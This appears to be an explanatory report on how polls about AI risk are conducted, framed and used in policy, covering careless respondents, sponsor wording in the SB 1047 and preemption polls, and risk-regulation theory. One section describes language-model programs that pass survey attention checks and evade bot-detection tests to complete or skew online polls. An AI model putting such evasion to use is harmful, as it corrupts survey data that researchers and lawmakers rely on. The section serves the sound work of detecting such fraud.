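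Internet searches give some evidence of what people do when no pollster is asking. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after 2022, despite several widely reported warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose during news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a story about a particular child can raise more interest in regulation than a warning about human extinction, but this is only one episode.

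Messages about weapons of mass destruction did noticeably better than messages about existential risk, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, although an engineered plague could kill as many people as a runaway AI. People already know what weapons are and that governments try to control them. A campaigner worried about AI catastrophe might therefore persuade more people by talking about terrorists using AI to make a virus than about AI acting by itself.

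## Who answers the poll

Two polls with the same wording can get different results because different people answered them. Pollsters can correct for only some of the differences between the groups.

### How panels recruit

In the United States, probability panels usually start from the Postal Service's list of home addresses. The pollster picks addresses at random and mails the residents an invitation to join a panel and take occasional online surveys. Opt-in panels find people through advertisements, sign-up pages and websites that offer rewards for taking surveys. They usually fill quotas, such as a set number of women or people under 30.

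Even when pollsters invite people at random, many decline. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. Response rates for telephone polls average under 10%. Refusals bias a poll when the people who refuse have different opinions from those who answer. Trump supporters, for example, have been less willing than others to take part in probability surveys, which helps explain why polls have been wrong about his share of the vote.

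Probability panels are still more accurate on most subjects. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test of three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 people. The researchers weighted all six the same way and compared the answers with reliable figures, mostly from the government, on 28 subjects such as health and work. The probability panels were wrong by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

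Most research on AI opinion uses samples that are less accurate than probability samples. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues examined, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used quotas or other adjustments to make their samples more representative, and 43% recruited people online without such adjustments.

### What weighting can repair

Weighting makes some respondents count more than others so that the sample matches the population. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample, the pollster counts each of them twice and each older person about 0.89 times.

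This works only if the young people who answered resemble the young people who didn't. Suppose 60% of young adults in the country are worried about AI but only 40% of those in the sample are, while half of older adults are worried in both the country and the sample.

| | Calculation | Share worried |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% | 52% |
| Sample before weighting | 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 50% | 49% |
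| Sample after weighting | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 50% | 48% |

Here, weighting makes the result slightly worse because it doubles the influence of an unusual group of young people. The pollster would need to weight by whatever made them unusual, such as trust in technology companies, but no census records that. Quotas have the same limitation. Druckman and colleagues point out that the right quotas depend on the question, and a survey with many questions may need different quotas for each.

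Experiments are less vulnerable than polls to bias from who answers. When researchers randomly give people different messages, opt-in samples often show effects in the same direction as probability samples. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines don't distract people from present harms is therefore more reliable than an estimate, from the same Prolific panel, of how many Americans fear extinction.

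### What a margin of error covers

A margin of error accounts for the chance variation in random sampling. When a proportion p of n respondents give an answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a pollster drew many random samples of the same size, about 95% of the results would be within this margin of the true figure.

For a result of 50% from 2,064 people, the margin-of-error formula gives 2.2 points, the same margin reported for Politico's September poll on whether AI would destroy humanity. The reported margin therefore includes almost no allowance for weighting, which usually widens the margin because the result depends more heavily on some people than on others. For a subgroup of 200 people, the formula gives 6.9 points.

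A change between two surveys also has a wider margin of error than either survey alone. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, which gives a margin of 1.7 points. If the earlier survey was the same size, the margin on the change was about 2.3 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

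The margin-of-error formula doesn't cover refusals, confusing questions or false answers. For a sample of 5,000 people, it gives a margin of at most 1.4 points, but the opt-in samples in the 2021 test were off by 5.8 points on average, and even the probability panels were off by 2.6. Using the formula for an opt-in poll also requires assuming that the volunteers behave like a random sample, which the formula cannot test.

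### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an attempt to repeat the result. In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 members of its probability panel the question in the same words and format. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

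The likely cause was "bogus respondents", who answer as quickly as possible to collect a reward. Many claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because pollsters often seek more people in those groups. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the political scientist John Sides (2024) warns against concluding that every opt-in poll is wrong. He notes that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. YouGov, which ran the Holocaust poll for *The Economist*, is also one of the better opt-in pollsters. Sides recommends particular caution when a finding comes from a small subgroup and concerns a controversial subject.

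### Why careless answers inflate rare beliefs

A simple formula shows why the Holocaust question was so vulnerable:

observed share = (1 − c)p + cq

Here p is the true share who hold a belief, c is the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and q is the rate at which careless respondents pick the answer in question. The formula assumes that the careless respondents' real opinions are like everyone else's. Suppose that 10% answer carelessly and pick "yes" half the time:

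| True share | From careful respondents | From careless respondents | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.1 × 50% = 5% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 0.9 × 70% = 63% | 0.1 × 50% = 5% | 68% |

The rare belief looks almost twice as common as it is, and more than half of its apparent supporters weren't paying attention. The poll understates the common belief by only two points. The error is c × (q − p), where c is the share of respondents who answer carelessly, q is the share of those careless respondents who report the belief, and p is the share of people who actually hold it. Careless answers therefore pull every result towards q, and they overstate a belief most when p is far below q.

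Poll estimates of rare beliefs about AI are therefore much less certain than estimates of common worries. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years. If 10% of respondents had answered carelessly, and half of those had chosen "moderately likely" or higher, the true figure would have been about 4.4%. Under the same assumptions, if a poll showed 73% concern, the true figure would be about 76%.

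The value of q depends partly on how the pollster groups the answers. Someone who picks at random from "very", "somewhat", "not so" and "not at all" concerned has a 25% chance of counting as very concerned and a 50% chance of counting as at least somewhat concerned. Some careless people also favour positive answers. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 78% of bogus respondents approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law he opposed. If q were 80%, a true 5% would appear as 12.5% in the poll.

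Carelessness was probably not the only problem with the Holocaust poll. By the formula, turning 3% into 20% with q at 50% would require about 36% of the supposed young people to answer carelessly. In the same poll, 48% of them opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. For carelessness alone to produce that gap, the careless 36% would have had to choose an anti-abortion answer about 92% of the time. Real differences between the two samples, or chance, may have contributed to the gap.

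### How many people answer carelessly?

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist. In total, 18% failed at least one of the four questions.

Screening out those people cut the share of respondents who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, from 7% to 1%. But matching respondents to voter records, a method some political pollsters use, raised the share to 12%, because many honest people had refused to give their name and address and some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched a real voter.

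Screening also made the sample's reported 2024 vote less accurate. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, and their answers had partly hidden the sample's excess of Democratic voters. A pollster who removes careless answers can therefore still have an unrepresentative sample.

### The example of political violence

Polls about political violence show how much careless answers can matter to policymakers. Earlier surveys asked Americans how justified "violence" by their own party was, and counted four of the five answers as support. If no respondents supported violence but 31% answered at random, the question would show 24.8% support (0.31 × 0.8).

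Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, asked about specific crimes and checked whether respondents could remember which state the crime had happened in. In one experiment about a politically motivated murder, 34% of those who failed this check called the killer's actions justified, compared with 4% of those who passed. The median estimate of support for violence fell from 18.5% in earlier work to 2.9% in theirs. Part of the drop came from clearer questions, so inattentive respondents don't account for all of it.

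People who forget a detail might also have different opinions from people who remember it, so dropping them gives a precise estimate only if the pollster guesses their views. In another experiment, the estimated range for support was 1.8% to 4.2%, but it widened to 0.9% to 25% when Westwood and colleagues assumed nothing about the true views of people who failed the attention check.

Careless answers can also create false links between two opinions or habits. Suppose 900 people answer a poll carefully. Of these, 300 use AI daily, and 5% of both daily users and everyone else expect extinction within 10 years. Another 100 people answer carelessly. Eighty of them claim to use AI daily, and half of both those 80 and the other 20 say they expect extinction. The poll will show that 14% of daily users expect extinction but only 6% of everyone else, even though daily use made no difference among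 the people who answered carefully.

### People who are interested in AI

People who follow AI closely may be more likely to join or finish a survey about it. There is good evidence of a similar problem with politics, where people who vote are apparently more willing to take surveys. All three probability panels in the 2021 test overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though the researchers had weighted for volunteering and voter registration.

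If people interested in AI are more likely to answer, polls could either understate or overstate worry about it. Suppose that 30% of adults are very interested in AI and 20% of them complete a survey, compared with 10% of everyone else. The interested group will then be 46% of respondents. If 40% of interested people and 60% of the rest are worried, the poll will show 51% worried when the true figure is 54%. But if people follow AI because it frightens them, and 80% of the interested group are worried, the poll will show 69% when the true figure is 66%.

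Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific members saw less risk from AI than people in a more representative sample. Having too many AI enthusiasts on the panel could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the samples. Pollsters can reduce the overrepresentation of enthusiasts by leaving AI out of the invitation and asking about it alongside other subjects. Panels that people join before they know the topics also help, though members can still quit a survey that bores them.

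### Language models that take surveys

Language models can now complete online surveys in place of people. Westwood (2025) built a program that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, and warned in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that someone could use such a program to deliberately change a poll's result.

Panel companies replied that a program can pass one survey much more easily than it can remain on a panel. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, argues that platforms such as Prolific, his employer, verify accounts and track members' behaviour over months or years. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which Gordon co-wrote, adds that completing a survey from a link is different from running a panel account undetected. Westwood had demonstrated only that a program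 could do the first.

Prolific also funded a study that looked for automated answers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test its detection tool.

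A more independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates but a similar pattern. It used five tests, including typing patterns and instructions that only a machine could read. Of the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed online may have been people pasting in a chatbot's answers, and the Verasight figure represents only nine people.

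Questions about AI may be especially vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among the rest. The formula for careless answers also applies here, but q may differ from 50% because language models tend to favour socially approved answers (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*).

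An expert with full knowledge of the tests designed a program that evaded them every time, but using it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone trying to earn money, but it might not deter someone who wanted lawmakers to see a particular result. That person would still need enough accounts to affect the poll.

Probability panels are safer because the pollster chooses whom to invite, so a program can't sign up on its own. A member could still have a chatbot answer the survey. Face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the risk, but they are slow and expensive.

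### Checking a methods statement

Most serious pollsters publish a statement of how they conducted a poll. A reader can use it to look for each of these problems:

| Problem | What to look for | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Random selection of addresses or phone numbers, or the name of the panel | "Nationally representative" with no account of how people joined |
| Weighting | The characteristics the pollster used | Only age and sex, or no weighting |
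| Margin of error | The number of people in the group behind the headline, and whether the margin allows for weighting | The whole sample's margin applied to a subgroup |
| Careless answers | Trap questions and the number of people removed | A rare belief in an opt-in poll with no checks |
| Interest in AI | The invitation, the other topics covered and the share who quit partway | An invitation that advertised a survey about AI |
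| Automated answers | The platform, the dates, identity checks and tests designed to detect AI | An unnamed online source, or only ordinary attention checks |

Roser gives the recruitment method, sample size and dates for each of the five AI surveys he compares. Quinnipiac called random phone numbers, and the others used panels that had recruited members at random, mostly by mail. Readers can tell from these details that respondents did not enroll themselves, but not whether people interested in AI were more likely to finish the survey.

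If the pollster publishes the answers to trap questions, readers can compare them with the poll's headline result. When 10% of respondents say they have been to the International Space Station, careless answers could account for all of the 9% who say they expect AI to cause extinction within 10 years.

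## How poll results reach lawmakers

Several people handle a poll result before a lawmaker sees it. A sponsor pays for the poll and approves the questions, a press officer picks one or two of the answers, an editor shortens them into a headline, and a politician or lobbyist may repeat the headline. Any of them can change the impression the result gives without saying anything false.

### Who pays for polls about AI

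News organisations and universities sponsor many of the best-known polls. They usually aren't trying to get a bill passed or blocked, but they do want attention, which alarming results attract.

Other sponsors want a particular policy. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which wants stricter regulation to prevent AI catastrophe, is unusually open about this. In its press release *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the institute describes its mission as channelling how Americans feel to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also plans to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. On the industry side, the trade association TechNet pays the firm Morning Consult to poll voters about AI laws.

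A sponsor can promote its goal without faking poll results. Suppose four reasonable descriptions of the same bill would get 40%, 48%, 55% and 63% support. A business group could publish the 40% and a safety group the 63%, and both would be reporting real answers. Averaging the two wouldn't necessarily help, because the average depends on which groups could afford a poll.

### From an extinction poll to its headlines

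Politico had no obvious stake in a bill, but some headlines still changed the meaning of its September 2026 poll result. The poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune stayed close to this finding, with a headline about a majority who "see risk". On the same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented that judgment as fear. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented it as terror.

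The reported answers don't support the word "terrified". People can see a moderate risk and feel fairly calm about it, and 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who answered "moderate". An editor who counted only "significant" and "almost certain" could have written that 37% of Americans saw a serious risk. The headlines also left out the 22% who saw a very small risk or none, although Landymore gives that figure in the article.

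The poll also included a policy question. According to The Express Tribune, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the possible benefits. A senator deciding how to vote on a pause would learn more from these answers than from the 63% extinction result, which all three outlets put in the headline.

Common Dreams set a quotation from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, beside the figure: "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place". The quotation doesn't mention the poll, so the pairing isn't evidence that the poll influenced him. Another Common Dreams article that month reported a Data for Progress poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligent systems. Among more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported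 it and 25% opposed. When Sanders argued for federal action on the day the poll came out, however, his evidence was warnings from people who build AI.

Pollsters also choose which of their own results to emphasize. The title of the Quinnipiac University Poll's September release said that 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. The finding that more people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents came further down, although the university's computer scientist stressed it in the same release. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) then shortened the release's concern about a "potential threat" to "fear".

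Even a balanced poll can seem to favour one fear if two results are tied and the headline mentions only one. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Fortune's headline mentioned human control but not workers.

### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

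In 2024, supporters and opponents of a California AI bill polled the state within weeks of each other and got opposite results. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies developing the most powerful AI models to make plans for preventing mass casualties and other severe damage. The American Prospect reports that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million to train a model. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm, or was about to, if the developer had ignored its safety plan or the plan fell short of industry best practice.

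AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told respondents in July that the bill would "require that companies that develop advanced AI conduct safety tests" and mentioned liability for catastrophic harm if companies had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents then read arguments from both sides, including supporters' warning about biological weapons and opponents' claim that supporters were fearmongering. After reading these, 59% were in favour of the bill and 20% were against it.

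The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored a poll in August. According to *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents read that "small startup companies" might face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such regulations might drive companies and jobs out of California. The question gave no argument in favour and didn't mention safety. Just before it, respondents had read an estimate that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. This time, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

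Wiener said the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". According to The American Prospect, the Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. The bill did include fines, but a startup would have risked them only after spending more than $100 million on one model, so the phrase "small startup companies" was badly misleading.

More polls followed, most of them from the bill's supporters. In early August, while Anthropic was asking for changes to the bill, AIPI's *Poll* found 65% support for the existing version. A month later, while the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's official co-sponsors, published a national survey, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

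| Poll in 2024 | Sponsor's position | Who answered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, in The American Prospect, May | For the bill | Californians | 77% | |
| AIPI, 9 July | For regulation | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | For regulation | Californians | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | Against the bill | 1,005 likely voters in California | 28% | 46% |
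| AIPI, in The American Prospect, late August | For regulation | Californians | 70% | |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | For the bill | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% wanted Newsom to sign | |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | One on each side | 1,018 likely voters in California | 62% | 25% |

The last poll in the table is the most informative. After critics objected to its earlier questions, AIPI wrote new ones with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who was sceptical of regulating AI. Their description of the bill included audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. They also gave a more sophisticated argument against it, that the bill could harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and concentrate power in a few companies.

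Support led by 37 points in the joint poll, compared with 39 in AIPI's July poll and 40 in early August. If slanted wording had produced AIPI's earlier leads, a question that a sceptic helped write should have shown a much smaller one. The Chamber's result therefore looks like the outlier, and its one-sided question is the obvious reason. The joint poll leaves some doubt, since AIPI again used online panels and legislators had amended the bill since July. Many respondents had also probably never heard of the bill, so they were judging it by a paragraph they had just read.

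The lead shrank when the joint poll gave people more to consider:

| What people chose between in the joint poll | For | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting or opposing the bill | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Supporters' or opponents' arguments | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| The two sides, with prominent backers of each named | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the named supporters, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was among the opponents. The press release's title used the first row, which was defensible because that row was the direct question about the bill. But a campaign in which voters hear from both sides' famous allies might look more like the third row.

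The Chamber's poll reached political insiders quickly. Politico's California newsletter mentioned it shortly before the final votes, but the Chamber had not yet published the full results, so readers could not check the question. The newsletter also noted that other polls disagreed. The State Assembly passed the bill anyway, but its vote is weak evidence that AIPI's polls swayed lawmakers, because the State Senate had already passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, before AIPI's July survey.

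Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused too narrowly on the largest models. One result from the July survey suggests that ignoring the majority carried little electoral risk. If their state representative supported the bill, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. The 38% figure is probably too high, because AI is a low priority for voters.

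### Polling on federal preemption

Congress has since argued over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In mid-2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to a military spending bill that November, and both sides had polls ready to cite.

For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Voters chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. That same month, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, had YouGov ask about a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The institute's *Poll* reports that 57% opposed the provision, 19% supported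 it and 24% were unsure.

Both results can be accurate. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 28% of voters (71 + 57 − 100) want a national policy but don't want Congress to block state laws. Those voters may want both levels of government to act. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, supports this directly. It found that 73% of voters wanted states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% opposed the ten-year ban in the budget bill.

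TechNet's question had no answer option for people who wanted both or didn't know. Some respondents to the Institute for Family Studies' question may have objected to putting an AI rule in a military spending bill, whatever they thought of preemption.

TechNet's most quoted figure came from an earlier survey, and TechNet dropped a qualification when it used the figure to appeal to Congress. In the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), from June, 71% chose a national policy when first asked. Respondents then answered nine more questions, most of which presented reasons to dislike separate state laws, such as losing to China or burdening small companies. When asked again, 76% chose a national policy. TechNet's press release, *New Poll*, led with 76% and explained lower down that people had first heard about "options for regulating AI development". In an article urging Congress to act, TechNet's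 chief executive, Linda Moore, wrote that 76% of voters supported a single national policy, without including that explanation. She added that voters' reasoning was "simple": a patchwork of state laws would make the country less competitive. Respondents had encountered that reason in the survey before they were asked the second time.

The persuasion added only about four points, so TechNet's figure would have been nearly as high if it had used the first answer. The choice between one policy and 50 affected the result far more.

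In the November survey, 68 percent agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to spot vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet's list of key findings left out "national" and reported that states should not set "security standards", which is a broader claim. Many people who don't want California to set national security standards would presumably still let it require a hospital chatbot to protect patients' records.

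Opponents of preemption use polls to target individual politicians. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* publicised a poll in which 70% of Democratic voters wanted their congressional leaders to oppose a preemption bill. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, collects favourable results from many surveys. Combining surveys reduces only random error, even though a long list looks stronger than one poll. If campaigners chose which surveys to include, or if most of the surveys described preemption in the same unfavourable way, adding more would not remove the bias.

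In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, polled the districts of two members of Congress who were sponsoring a preemption bill together. Its *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of 866 likely voters in Republican Jay Obernolte's California district opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic risk, and 63% of 637 likely voters in Democrat Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district took the equivalent position. "Weaken" is the group's description, and Obernolte and Trahan could reasonably say that they were replacing state rules with federal ones. If the poll questions also used "weaken," the results would be poor evidence of how constituents viewed that replacement.

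### What lawmakers think their constituents want

Polls could help lawmakers, many of whom misjudge their voters' views. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked what share of constituents held particular views on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors.

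Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may misjudge public opinion because they hear more from some groups than others, since Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years. AI wasn't among the nine issues studied, so politicians may not err in the same direction on it, but they might err for the same reason. A legislator who hears about AI mostly from technology companies, or mostly from people who fear extinction, could easily mistake their views for the district's.

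### Whether polls change what lawmakers do

In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether seeing poll results changes how legislators vote. New Mexico's governor had called a special summer session to consider several spending proposals, and the researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about them. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. Because the legislators were chosen at random, receiving the results probably caused the difference.

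Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter found much less effect in two larger experiments, described in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). They invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' views, based on a large national survey from 2016. Despite repeated contact, only 11% opened it. Those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

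The two teams' results don't directly conflict, because Butler and Nickerson recorded votes, while Kalla and Porter tested how accurately legislators perceived public opinion. A legislator might vote differently after seeing a letter and still not remember the percentage months later.

The way the information arrived probably mattered too. New Mexico's legislators received a poll result about proposals they were about to vote on, while the dashboard covered many issues, wasn't tied to a particular vote, and required legislators to go and look. Low readership limits a poll's effect. If reading a poll changed the minds of 30 in every 100 legislators, but only 11 in 100 read it, only about 3 in 100 of all legislators would change their minds. But low readership can't explain why the legislators who did open the dashboard learned nothing.

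New Mexico's legislators may also have had fewer fixed beliefs about what their voters wanted, because the proposals were new and the legislators are unpaid and have few staff to research opinion for them. On long-running national issues, politicians tend to have firm beliefs about their voters and may distrust a poll result that contradicts them. Chance is another possible explanation, because the experiment covered one legislature during one session.

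An AI bill resembles the New Mexico case in that it is usually new, it often divides both parties, and legislators can receive a district poll just before they vote. But New Mexico's legislators had one set of results from academics with no stake in the outcome. A California legislator in August 2024 could find support for SB 1047 at 28% or 70%, depending on who had paid for the poll. A busy legislator could ignore both polls or believe the more convenient one. Obernolte and Trahan would also have had good reason to distrust a poll that their opponents announced in a press release attacking them.

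Polls compete with other ways of getting a lawmaker's attention, such as stories and expert information. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested these two in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), a field experiment on AI policy with more than 7,000 state legislators. Working with a think tank, they sent emails that contained a story, expert information or a more generic message, and tracked whether legislators engaged with them, for example by clicking links. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did.

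A click on a link doesn't show that a legislator will change a vote, and the experiment didn't test emails containing poll results. But it suggests why an advocate might not rely on a percentage alone. A legislator who would skip a table of survey results might open an email about one family whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot.

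## How much weight public fear should have in policy

Lawmakers with an accurate poll still have to decide how to respond to it. If 73% of the public are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, they could treat that concern as a reason to act, as a mistake to correct, or as a harm in itself. Legal scholars and psychologists have debated this choice for decades, mostly in discussions of pollution, nuclear power and terrorism.

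### The case for letting experts set priorities

Stephen Breyer, a judge who joined the US Supreme Court a year later, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads American regulators to spend huge sums on tiny risks. One of his examples was a waste site in New Hampshire, where removing the last of the contamination would cost about $9.3 million. The extra cleanup would have made the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set priorities across agencies.

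In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for such spending. He argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. In the summer of 2001, for example, American news outlets mentioned shark attacks hundreds of times in a month. Officials eventually adopted new rules, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

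Elected politicians have strong incentives to respond to such fears, so Sunstein wants specialists with some independence from politics to check whether a risk is serious and whether a rule is worth its cost. But he doesn't think officials should simply ignore unfounded fear, because it is unpleasant and can cause further harm, as when people stop flying and airlines lose money. He would try informing people first. If that failed, he would accept a cheap measure whose main benefit was to calm them.

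Such a measure can also backfire. Sunstein notes that a compulsory label on genetically modified food might suggest a danger that doesn't exist. A law requiring hospitals to warn patients that AI helped read their scans could have the same effect, and some patients might refuse a useful test.

### Whether the argument fits AI catastrophe

People seem to have only a vague idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. When researchers changed the question, the surveyed college graduates' median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, so they can't have had a firm number in mind.

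But the public hasn't reacted to AI as it did to sharks. Sunstein expects vivid fears to produce strong demands for government action, but few voters make AI a priority, even among those who think extinction is likely. He also describes the opposite error, treating a small risk as zero, and thinks the government should protect people from such risks anyway. So on his account, the low priority voters give AI is no better than high concern as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

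Sunstein makes an exception for uncertainty, which he distinguishes from risk because people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. Under uncertainty, he thinks it is reasonable to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. This exception could matter a great deal for AI. AI catastrophe arguably belongs under uncertainty because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

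Maximin gives little help with actual AI laws, however. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to make companies test their most powerful models. The worst outcome is extinction with or without the law, because the tests might miss something. Even a national ban has the same worst outcome, because another country could build the system. Under maximin, all three options are therefore equal, although the tests might make extinction much less likely. To choose among them, legislators need at least a rough view of how much each would change the odds.

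Sunstein also objects that precaution can justify either regulating or not regulating, because regulation creates its own risks. Halting AI research could delay a treatment for the next pandemic, for example, and a legislator who considers only the worst outcome of continuing the research would overlook that risk.

### Values that a death count leaves out

Slovic drew a different lesson from similar psychological research. He accepted that laypeople are often wrong about the facts, but he thought their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that the experts left out. The qualities that make people dread a hazard, such as lack of control and involuntary exposure, can also be reasons to object to it.

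Suppose two AI driving systems each kill 100 people a year. One kills passengers who chose to ride, and the other kills pedestrians who had no say. Someone who counts only deaths would give the two systems equal priority. Someone who also cares about consent would fix the second system first, even knowing that the death tolls are equal.

This argument applies strongly to AI catastrophe, because a few companies would be putting everyone at risk, including people who never use AI and get none of the profits. But consent can't settle the matter by itself, because the size of the risk still matters, even to someone who objects to how it is shared. Airlines impose a tiny risk on everyone who lives under a flight path, and few people think each household should have a veto.

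Polls rarely separate such values from factual errors. One respondent may be "very concerned" because she believes chatbots already control nuclear missiles. Another may give the same answer knowing they don't, because he resents companies risking his children's lives. A pollster could tell them apart by correcting the factual mistake and asking again.

Sunstein accepts Slovic's point that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard, and he writes that governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders". He and Slovic therefore disagree partly about how often public fear is a blunder.

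*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argues that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express cultural values. It holds that people judge a danger partly by the vision of society that accepting or banning it would express. If so, experts who replace public fears with a cost-benefit analysis remove both the public's factual errors and its ideals from the law. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) adds that experts have cultural worldviews too, and that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as faulty reasoning.

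Kahan and colleagues also give what they consider the best defence of Sunstein's proposal. If every law about risk is a victory for one group's vision of society, politics may become bitter and intolerant. Dry cost-benefit analysis could keep that fight out of the law.

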